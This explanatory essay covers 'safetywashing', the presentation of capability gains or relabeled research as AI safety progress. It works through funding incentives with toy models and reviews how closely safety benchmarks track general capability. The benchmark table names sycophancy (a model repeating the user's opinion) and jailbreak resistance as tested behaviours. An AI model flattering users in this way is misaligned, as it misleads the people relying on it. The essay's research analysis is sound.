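# Safetywashing and relabeled capabilities work during surges of interest in AI safety

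## What safetywashing means and how it differs from a real change of direction

Safetywashing means presenting work or products as progress on AI safety when they do little for safety beyond what more powerful AI would have brought anyway. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which refers to misleading environmental claims, and has spread among AI researchers since 2022. The concept is useful for judging how much of the work would be new if AI safety suddenly gained ten times the money and people. Some researchers would take up problems they had never worked on, while others could continue their existing work under a new grant title.

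In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, of the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety full time, out of more than 11,000 employees. Ten times as many would be about a third of everyone at the four companies, so an increase of that size would take mass hiring, mass transfers or, most easily, a looser way of counting. Three of the companies objected that the estimate was too low, and Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, replied that safety runs through all its key teams. A company that takes this view could announce a far larger safety staff without anyone changing jobs.

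Money may come into AI safety sooner than people do. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on AI politics, Leicht expected employees of the leading developers to become very rich as their companies went public, and many of them to spend money on AI safety policy. Leicht hoped this money would do a lot of good but warned that too much of it can change a field for the worse.

### Safety research, capabilities research and the overlap

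Capabilities research is research that mainly makes AI systems better at most tasks at once. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes general capabilities as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sound decisions in typical environments. Developers raise them by training larger models with more computing power and by using newer techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that governments set up after the AI Safety Summit, attributes much of the recent progress to these newer techniques.

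AI safety is harder to define. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that the field has no agreed boundary and defend the simplest one available, which counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes conceptual work on what could go wrong and studies of present systems, for instance by attacking a model as a malicious user would or tracing the computations inside it. It also includes methods of prevention, such as filtering dangerous material out of a model's training text. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom governments consult.

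Safety research and capabilities research overlap because one technique can serve both. For example, in training on human preferences, people compare a model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward the ones they liked. Developers can fairly call this safety work, since it teaches a model to do what people want. But people like clever answers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that when the preferences concern summaries, answers to questions and computer code, satisfying them can amount to making the model more intelligent.

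Truthfulness has the same problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika break it into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). A model that has absorbed more facts will make more true statements without being any more honest. Capabilities work can also improve safety, since the initial training on a large body of data, which developers do to make models more capable, also makes them more robust to unusual inputs.

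*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety tests, contrasts AI with ordinary computer systems, where people can readily tell a gain in speed from a gain in security. In AI, gains in capability and safety arrive together, and their combined effect on risk is mixed. A more capable system causes fewer random accidents, but it can do more damage when used by someone who means harm.

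### The analogy with greenwashing

Adam Scholl proposed the word in July 2022 in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Scholl began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that present it as proof of environmental stewardship. The spending claim came from a book hostile to the company, and Scholl added in a footnote that it might be misleading.

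The preserve is real. Chevron's *el segundo blue butterfly*, a fact sheet from the refinery where the insect lives, describes a fence, a weed-control program and more than 15,000 transplanted buckwheat plants, which the butterfly needs to survive. The species once ranged over 36 square miles and now has two small patches left, one of them at the refinery. This is the company's own account, but Scholl's argument doesn't depend on its being false. Greenwashing, as Scholl described it, often does some good. The signs that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up are surely sincere. Scholl suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if water cost less.

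This led Scholl to predict that as the field of AI alignment grew, people would have a stronger incentive to make themselves or their projects look more useful to it than they were. Alignment, the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was attracting more resources and attention every year. The prediction is about the incentive, and the post offers only one case of someone acting on it. A new company wanted to train AI models to operate every API, the interfaces through which one program controls another, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl thought the project was probably harmful, but admitted to knowing nothing about it beyond the company's website.

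Larger cases have followed. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that 29 new research companies raised a combined $23 billion over two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence Inc., says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Readers can't tell from such a company's name whether it is doing safety research or capabilities research.

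Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. One commenter recalled hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, and thought the term was well known in that community. Scholl replied that a search before publishing had turned up little. The commenter suggested that most of those conversations had taken place on Twitter and perhaps Slack, which would explain why the search found little but doesn't prove the earlier use. Scholl's post still gave the term a written definition that later writers could cite.

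### Two definitions, and a case where they disagree

Later writers have used the word in two senses, one of which concerns public relations. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 forum post, defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company might choose whichever notion of safety suits it, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The harms listed in the post include a false sense of security and the loss of a reason to improve, because a company that already has the public's approval does not need to do real safety work to get it.

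The other sense concerns measurement. For Ren and colleagues, safetywashing happens when people treat techniques as safety research even though they do not "disproportionately" improve a system's safety compared with its other properties. For example, a lab might train a larger model that scores higher on a safety test, then report the score as a safety advance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also uses the word for ordinary growth in model size or computing power that passes as safety progress. This is a real concern because Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined closely track general capability.

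Behind the measurement sense lies the idea of differential safety progress: improvement in safety beyond what gains in general capability bring by themselves. It can be put as a small formula. Let *S* be a model's score on a safety test, *C* its general capability, and *f(C)* the safety score one would expect of a model with that capability and no special safety work. Then

$$D = S - f(C)$$

is the model's safety margin, and a technique makes differential progress when it raises *D*. Raising *S* is not enough, since a more capable model raises *f(C)* as well. On a test where more capable models tend to do worse, the logic reverses, and a technique that merely holds the score steady while capability grows has achieved something.

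Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than Model A on a safety measure and has the same general capabilities. Model C also does better than Model A on safety, but only because it is more capable overall, so its effect on total risk is unclear.

Model B has real counterparts, so research can meet this standard. In one of their examples, the detection of anomalous images, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better detectors, yet some methods improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy. A more recent example involves AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how such agents fail, reports that extra safety training reduced their vulnerability by substantially more than growth in capability would predict.

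The same work can be safetywashing under one definition but not the other. For example, a hypothetical company has a model that scores 60 on both a general exam and a truthfulness test. Across the industry, truthfulness scores rise point for point with exam scores. One team trains the model on more text, and both scores rise to 75. The team publishes the truthfulness result as safety research, in good faith, with the exam score beside it. This is safetywashing in the measurement sense because the expected truthfulness score also rose to 75, so *D* is still zero. It is probably not safetywashing in the public-relations sense, because no one appears to have misled the public about how safe the product is or what the company cares about.

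Meanwhile, two other employees build a filter that raises the share of weapons-related requests the model refuses from 60% to 95% without changing the exam score, which is differential progress by any reading. The company then runs advertisements presenting these two people as representative of its devotion to safety, while the other 498 employees work on making the model more powerful. Here the verdicts are reversed, because the research is sound but the campaign repeats the pattern of the butterfly preserve.

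The measurement sense is more useful for estimating how much new work a surge would bring, because it depends on what the research does rather than how it is advertised. It still requires an agreed list of safety properties, and no such list exists. *Beware safety-washing* counts it as a form of safetywashing when a company talks about "safety" but means that its models are unbiased and not hateful, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work on bias as full-fledged safety research. They also define the field by a project's aims, so a sincere project that achieves nothing is AI safety under their definition but fails Ren and colleagues' test.

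### Relabeling, redirection and dilution

Relabeling gives existing work a new name or justification without changing the work. Suppose a group has spent years raising models' scores on mathematics questions. When safety funding becomes available, its next proposal describes the same experiments as research on supervising advanced AI. Ren and colleagues mean this kind of relabeling when they describe some safety papers as "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary capabilities papers. But relabeling isn't always safetywashing. A group that has always studied how to defend models against attack may start calling its work AI safety, and the new name will be accurate. The field will still seem to have grown by one group, even though nobody is doing anything new.

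Redirection changes what people do. On November 30, 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*|

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. That would roughly double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted in March, though Anthropic rejects that count.

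If those people now work on different problems, this is redirection on a large scale. It may or may not yield differential safety progress, because part of the plan is to improve training data and training environments for alignment, which could also raise capabilities. Outsiders also have little means of checking. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary from December 2026, makes this complaint about a related rule. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but it exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

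Dilution is a fall in the share of genuine safety work among everything labeled as safety. Suppose 80 of 100 projects are genuine before a surge, and 300 of 1,000 are genuine after it. The share has dropped from 80% to 30%, so a newcomer who picks a project at random will usually pick one that isn't genuine. But the amount of genuine work has almost quadrupled. A critic who claims the surge reduced safety research would have to show that fewer than 80 genuine projects remained, perhaps because the new arrivals drew away money or people. That is a much stronger claim than dilution, and a falling share is not evidence for it.

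### Why intent is contested

Safetywashing can be unintentional, although researchers are likely to take the word as a charge of dishonesty because the most familiar form of greenwashing involves deception. Scholl allowed for sincere people from the start, and Ren and colleagues write that capability gains can pass for safety advances "intentionally or not". Financial regulators have settled on a similar position for greenwashing. In ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks*, the European Union's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities ask whether a statement clearly and fairly reflects how sustainable a company or product is, and add that misleading claims can spread unintentionally.

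A definition that leaves out intent is easier to apply, because people can check test scores but usually can't check motives. People who depend on an employer or a funder can also convince themselves that their work helps. But the term then covers both a cynical advertising campaign and an honest mistake about what a test measures, and AI researchers on forums have argued over whether someone who never meant to mislead should be blamed.

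## Why money and attention draw existing work under the safety label

Ordinary incentives can produce safetywashing. When funders, employers and the public start to care about AI safety, the "safety" label becomes more valuable. Relabeling existing work is easier than redirecting it, and reviewers can't fully tell the difference, so some relabeled work is accepted as safety work. Each step of this argument rests on an assumption that could be wrong, and the same funding could also lead people to take up new problems.

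### How the label pays

Ren and colleagues name three processes that lead to safetywashing. In "optimizing grant applications", researchers describe their work in terms of safety because grantmakers want safety, even though the work mostly advances capabilities. In "public relations", companies present capability gains as safety gains. Ren and colleagues think companies do this most when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. In "safety by association", people count research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it.

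Safety by association can happen without an application or advertisement. Suppose a company moves its mathematics team into its safety department. Many readers will treat the team's next paper as safety research, although nobody has claimed that it is. A surge of interest in AI safety would probably make this more common, since companies would create more safety teams. Ren and colleagues offer the three processes as explanations but don't measure how often each occurs.

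*Beware safety-washing* quotes a Vox article on "humanewashing", the practice of putting reassuring claims about animal welfare on meat products. In a survey by the food marketing firm C.O.nxt, such claims, along with the word "natural", made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. Shoppers can't see the farm, so producers benefit from the claims whether or not the animals live any better.

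This step assumes that work is rewarded for being labeled as safety. That assumption fails when a funder pays for a specific result. For instance, a prize for finding a fault deliberately hidden in a model goes to whoever finds it, whether or not they call their work safety.

### Why relabeling is cheaper than redirection

The Vox article says that many large meat producers changed their packaging and advertising because changing how they farm would have cost far more. Researchers face a similar choice. Relabeling a project may take a new title and introduction, while redirecting it means reading an unfamiliar literature, building new experiments and perhaps publishing less for a year or two.

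The choice can be put as a small formula. Let *V* be what a grant is worth to a researcher, *q* the chance that reviewers accept a genuine safety proposal, and *p* the chance that they accept a relabeled one. Redirection costs *c<sub>R</sub>* and relabeling costs *c<sub>L</sub>*. Redirection then pays better than relabeling only if

$$(q - p)\,V > c_R - c_L$$

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that relabeling costs a researcher $5,000 worth of time, redirection costs $90,000, and reviewers accept 80% of genuine proposals and 20% of relabeled ones. If a grant is worth $20,000 to the researcher, neither option is worth its cost. If a surge raises the grant's value to $100,000, relabeling has an expected profit of $15,000 and redirection an expected loss of $10,000, so the researcher relabels. At $200,000, the expected profit is $35,000 from relabeling and $70,000 from redirection,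 so the researcher does better by changing the work.

A moderate surge can therefore lead researchers to relabel their work, while a larger one leads them to redirect it. This depends on reviewers usually being able to tell relabeled work from redirected work. If they accepted both kinds of proposal equally often, *q* − *p* would be zero and no grant would be large enough to make redirection the better choice.

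The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal can separate genuine senders from false ones only if it costs them different amounts. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) applies this result to companies that exaggerate their use of AI. It argues that generative AI has removed this difference in cost, because a company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology for almost the same price whether or not the technology exists. The paper also cites two studies that put the rate of such gaps between talk and action at 12–15% in Chinese markets, with more in state-subsidized sectors. That fits the idea that money attracts relabeling, although the paper blames regulators who have grown too close to the industries they oversee.

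Relabeling is easier for groups whose work already overlaps with safety. A group that trains models to follow instructions could easily write a convincing safety proposal about its work, but a group that designs cooling systems for data centers would struggle to. A few groups, such as those that study attacks on image classifiers, may also find it easy to redirect their work toward safety.

### What reviewers can't see

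Funders scrutinize proposals more closely than finished projects. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that many violations therefore go unnoticed, and that low success rates give researchers who depend on grants strong incentives to cut corners. Almost all the evidence comes from surveys of people who were easy to reach, so it can't show how common the problem is. The paper also suggests that junior researchers pick up questionable habits by watching senior ones. They could likewise learn relabeling as the normal way to write a proposal.

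Reviewers of AI safety research face an added difficulty, because a gain in capability can look like a gain in safety. Researchers have tried to address this with norms such as testing safety methods on the same underlying model, so that a better score can't come from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues found that such norms have usually been weak. Early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later research drifted toward measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues expect that once a measure becomes popular, there will be strong pressure to raise scores simply by using a more capable model. The norm has held up better in research on detecting unusual inputs, where researchers still commonly keep the model constant.

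There is better evidence that unreliable review attracts applicants. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2023) models researchers who know how good their projects are and must decide whether applying is worth the effort. Reviewers see only a noisy indication of merit. As the noise increases, success depends less on merit, so more researchers with weaker projects apply.

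Adda and Ottaviani tested this on the European Research Council, the largest research funder in the European Union. After a 2014 reform, the council set each review panel's budget in proportion to its share of all applications, so fields had to compete for applicants. Adda and Ottaviani measured noise using reviewers' grades from a different funder, the Research Council of Norway. A field with one standard deviation more noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications and budget share. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

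This result supports the reviewer step, but the extra applicants were not necessarily relabeling their work. They may have had weaker projects, or good projects of a kind that reviewers disagree about. AI safety has no agreed boundary, so review in the field is probably noisy. Adda and Ottaviani also found that a field can benefit from keeping review noisy, because more applications bring it more money, although the average quality of funded projects falls.

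Perfect reviewers would keep relabeled work out, but they could cause a different problem. Suppose a funder always accepts 20% of applications, and 100 researchers know exactly how they rank. Only the top 20 have a reason to apply. But then only four of those 20 can win, so the other 16 stay away too, and eventually nobody applies. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. It arises when the number of grants shrinks along with the number of applications, so a foundation with a fixed sum to spend doesn't face it.

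A surge may also make the safety label less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were watching and in how easily they can make themselves look better. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their skill at looking good and less about what they would have done anyway. An AI safety proposal written when there was little money would show that its author cared about the problem, while the same proposal written during a surge might show only that the author is good at writing proposals. Frankel and Kartik add that a new audience can make the information worse for the old one. If journalists and governments start to reward the safety label, a foundation that has relied on it for years may learn less from it.

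Higher stakes can make a measure more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on standardized testing, compares similar students in Brazil who took the same exam either as a routine check on their schools or for admission to the country's top universities. When admission was at stake, the gap between rich and poor students grew, which suggests that rich students had paid for preparation. Yet the scores predicted university performance better. Preparing for the exam may have taught students something, or at least made them try. Writing a safety proposal might also teach a researcher something about safety, but retitling an old proposal would not.

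### How the share can fall while the amount rises

A surge of interest could make relabeled work the majority of accepted safety proposals, even if reviewers remain just as accurate. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of genuine safety proposals and 20% of relabeled ones. If a surge raises submissions from 40 genuine and 10 relabeled proposals to 60 genuine and 400 relabeled, relabeled work grows from 2 of 34 accepted proposals to 80 of 128.

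| | Genuine projects | Relabeled projects | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted before the surge | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| Accepted after the surge | 48 | 80 | 37.5% |
| Funded after the surge, if money covers only 64 | 24 | 40 | 37.5% |

If the funder can pay for every project the reviewers accept, the share of genuine work falls from 94% to 37.5%, but the number of genuine projects rises from 32 to 48. That number falls only if money runs short. Suppose the funder can pay for 64 of the 128 accepted projects and picks them at random. On average 24 will be genuine, eight fewer than before the surge, even though the funder is paying for nearly twice as many projects. It would need to fund 86 to get back to 32 genuine ones. The number of genuine projects funded therefore depends on how much money there is for each accepted project, as well as on how many relabeled projects get in.

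Small changes in the reviewers' accuracy make a large difference. If they accepted 5% of relabeled proposals instead of 20%, only 20 would get through, and about 45 of the 64 funded projects would be genuine. But the reviewers now have 460 proposals to read instead of 50, and they will probably read them less carefully. The example also treats a genuine project without a grant as lost, but some researchers would find other money and do the work anyway.

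### Companies that disclose only good news

Companies can mislead people without lying or relabeling anything. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. One of its examples is a US government program that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities outside the program reduced theirs.

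Their model has one firm with two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. The manager may not have learned both results yet. Outsiders can verify anything the firm discloses, so the manager can withhold results but can't lie about them. Investors value the firm according to what they know. If the firm reports only one result and it is a success, an activist investigates and punishes the firm if it hid a failure.

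Hiding a failure can raise a firm's value even when investors know that some firms do it. Suppose each firm has two results, each equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the manager learns each result half the time. A firm that knows of one success and one failure is worth 1 if it reports both. If it reports only the success, investors can't distinguish it from an honest firm that has had one success and is still waiting for its other result. Such honest firms are twice as common, so investors who allow for hidden failures value both kinds at about 1.33. The honest firm would be worth 1.5 if investors could be sure it was hiding nothing.

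Without a penalty, a firm with a mixed record always greenwashes. Lyon and Maxwell found that greenwashing stops once the expected penalty (the chance of punishment multiplied by its size) is at least as large as the difference between a good result and a bad one. But some firms respond to the penalty by saying nothing. These firms usually do well but often don't know their own results, and they would rather give up the credit for a success than admit to a failure. Firms that usually do badly, and know it, tend to become more open.

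An AI developer with a good result on one safety test and a bad result on another is in a similar position. The incentive to hide the bad result weakens as outsiders become more certain that the developer has run both tests, because they then take silence as a sign of a bad result. But the model takes the firm's activities as given, so it can't predict whether a surge would lead the developer to do different research. It also assumes that outsiders understand what a disclosed result means, and they may not understand safety scores even if the developer publishes all of them.

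Alarming events can also increase honest disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study showing that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. They interpret this as a response to closer scrutiny, which in their model leads firms with substantial environmental risks to disclose more.

### Why a surge could also bring real work

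Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to make their products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

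Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend. If there are five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas give about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximize total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment, since it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

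The model assumes that the agencies are alike, that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that the agencies alone bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Money spent on safety always improves safety in the model, because the agencies can't relabel other work. The model is a good argument that companies will do real safety work when failures are frequent and expensive for customers, who will notice if the work was fake. It doesn't apply as easily to research on rare disasters, where a customer could go for years without finding out.

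Grants can also bring in people who already want to work on safety but can't afford to. In the invented example, the surge brought in 20 more genuine applicants, but that number was arbitrary. With 100 genuine applicants instead of 60, reviewers would accept 80 genuine projects alongside the 80 relabeled ones, and a funder with money for 64 projects would support 32 of each. The amount of genuine work would then be the same as before the surge.

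People who relabel their work may later change it. A researcher who has won a safety grant will meet other safety researchers, attract students who care about the subject and hear questions they can't answer with their old work. If one in five of the 40 relabeled projects in the example became genuine safety research, that would add eight to the 24 and again bring the total to 32. But researchers have little reason to change their work if funders will renew their grants anyway, so whether they do depends largely on what funders ask for at renewal.

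## How closely safety benchmarks track general capability

Reviewers can use benchmark scores to catch relabeled work only if ordinary capabilities research doesn't raise the same scores. In a 2024 study of several dozen language models, Ren and colleagues tested whether the models with the best general abilities also got the best safety scores. They found that around half of safety tests closely track general capability.

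The study covers 26 chat models, trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and 27 base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. They include versions of Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mistral, and range from 500 million to 180 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All are open models, because it is hard to obtain the probabilities that closed models assign to each possible answer. When Ren and colleagues tested the closed model GPT-4o on most of the same capability tests, it scored well above every open model. The main results therefore didn't cover the strongest systems even in 2024, and models have become much more capable since.

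### Turning twelve tests into one capabilities score

To measure general capabilities, Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks that nobody presents as safety tests, including school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA), logic puzzles (LogiQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and a broad academic exam (MMLU). Scores are more spread out on some tests than on others, so the researchers first standardized each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.

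The second step was principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many measurements with a few numbers. Imagine a chart on which each model is a point, with its mathematics score on one axis and its logic score on the other. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on the line summarizes both scores. With 12 tests the chart has 12 dimensions, but the idea is the same. Written as a formula, model *i* gets

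$$\text{capabilities score}_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i12}$$

where *z<sub>ij</sub>* is its standardized score on test *j*. The method chooses the weights *w*, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the resulting scores differ as much as possible from one model to another.

With only two tests that tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score zero. Among the real chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56. The scores are relative to the other models, so a negative score doesn't mean a model has no abilities.

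This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% of the variation in the base models' results. It can stand in for 12 tests because models that do well on one of them usually do well on the rest. If every pair of tests had the same correlation *r*, the first component would account for (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variation, which is only 8% if the tests were uncorrelated. The average correlation for chat models was 0.675, which gives 70%, almost exactly the reported share.

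*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same method to newer models and harder tests. The first component captures about half of the variation in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a simple average of the scores. The pattern therefore holds for the newer models, but more weakly.

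Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each model. Where developers hadn't published this, they estimated it as

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, for example, would have needed about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the choice of capability tests. For base models, compute and the capabilities score turned out to put the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 96.5%.

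### What counts as a high correlation

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. On tests that attack a model, for instance, they counted the share of attacks that failed. They then calculated

$$\text{capabilities correlation} = \text{corr}_{\text{models}}(\text{capabilities score},\ \text{safety score})$$

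using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. If *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and no models are tied, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety. The differences are 0, −1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. The correlation is therefore 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which Ren and colleagues would write as 90%. The possible values run from −100% for reversed orders to 100% for identical ones.

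A correlation of 80% means that capability explains 64% of the variation in safety ranks (0.8 squared), not 80%. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. In the example, the correlation would be 90% even if all five safety scores lay between 70.1 and 70.5, a gain too small to advertise as a breakthrough. Ren and colleagues therefore also consider the slope, meaning how steeply safety scores rise with capability. A benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

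"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" gives several reference points for judging how closely a safety benchmark correlates with general capability. The math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation among the capability benchmarks is 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is about as closely tied to general capability as those benchmarks are to one another. The paper treats anything below 40% as low.

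The 67.5% figure is probably not specific to the models of 2024. Epoch AI has since found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among capability benchmarks, using a collection that includes much newer models. It also points out that such figures depend on the range of models. Almost any test will rank a very old model and a very new one in the same order, which raises correlations. The models in the 2024 study varied enormously in size, so a group of closely matched models might have given lower figures.

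A sample of 26 models also leaves considerable uncertainty. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 82% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 92%, and one of 40% would have an interval of about zero to 69%. Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, but eight of the 26 chat models belong to the same Qwen family. The highest correlations are well above the 40% threshold, but little can be concluded from whether a benchmark falls just above or just below it.

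### Tests on which more capable models look safer

The table gives the main results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
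| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and other distortions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
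| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated strings of text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resisting tricks that another model writes | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
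| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, biological | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are standard measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which many developers treat as part of alignment. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and its results correlate with capability more closely than the capability tests correlate with each other on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that these measures are very similar to ordinary capability benchmarks as goals for development.

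QuALITY and GPQA come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. GPQA's questions were meant to be so difficult that experts would need help to check an AI's answers. But a model's score on the test mostly reflects how much science it knows. Ren and colleagues go further and describe many of the field's methods as repackaged capabilities research that aims for better results in mathematics and question answering. The correlations alone can't establish this, since an experiment may use a hard exam only to test a method of supervision.

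TruthfulQA has 817 questions about things that people often get wrong. Among base models, scores had a 69.7% correlation with general capability, even though models trained on more of the internet might be expected to repeat more of its errors. The correlation depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. When chat models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the correlation between capability and truthfulness was only 32.8%, but a model can do well on that measure by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Once the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar dependence on the choice of metric in safety tests for AI agents.

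Parts of a single benchmark can also differ in how closely they correlate with capability. Chat models' results on the utilitarian questions in ETHICS had a 75.0% correlation with capability, compared with 38.8% for the questions about duties, which is just low enough to count as a low correlation. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize made-up information, the correlation ranged from 18.4% for question answering to about 89% for dialogue. A developer who wanted to show progress could choose the parts that rise most reliably with capability, and a reader who saw only the benchmark's name wouldn't know they had done so.

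Scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, closely track general capability. BBQ's ambiguous questions leave out information needed to answer them, so a model that picks one of the people described may be relying on a stereotype. Its other questions, included for comparison, supply that information and so test reading comprehension. Scores on these have a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety metric for its Gemma models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks other measures of bias.

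With 40% as the threshold, 11 of the 22 measures in the study's main results correlate highly with general capability, counting the three WMDP tests as one and including the image and calibration tests. This is the basis for saying that around half of safety benchmarks are open to safetywashing. However, this share of benchmarks is weak evidence of how much safety research is relabeled. Ren and colleagues left out whole areas that had no well-established benchmarks, including research on models' internal workings and on detecting hidden backdoors. Researchers can also use a highly correlated benchmark honestly if they hold the model constant.

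### Why robustness tests give opposite answers

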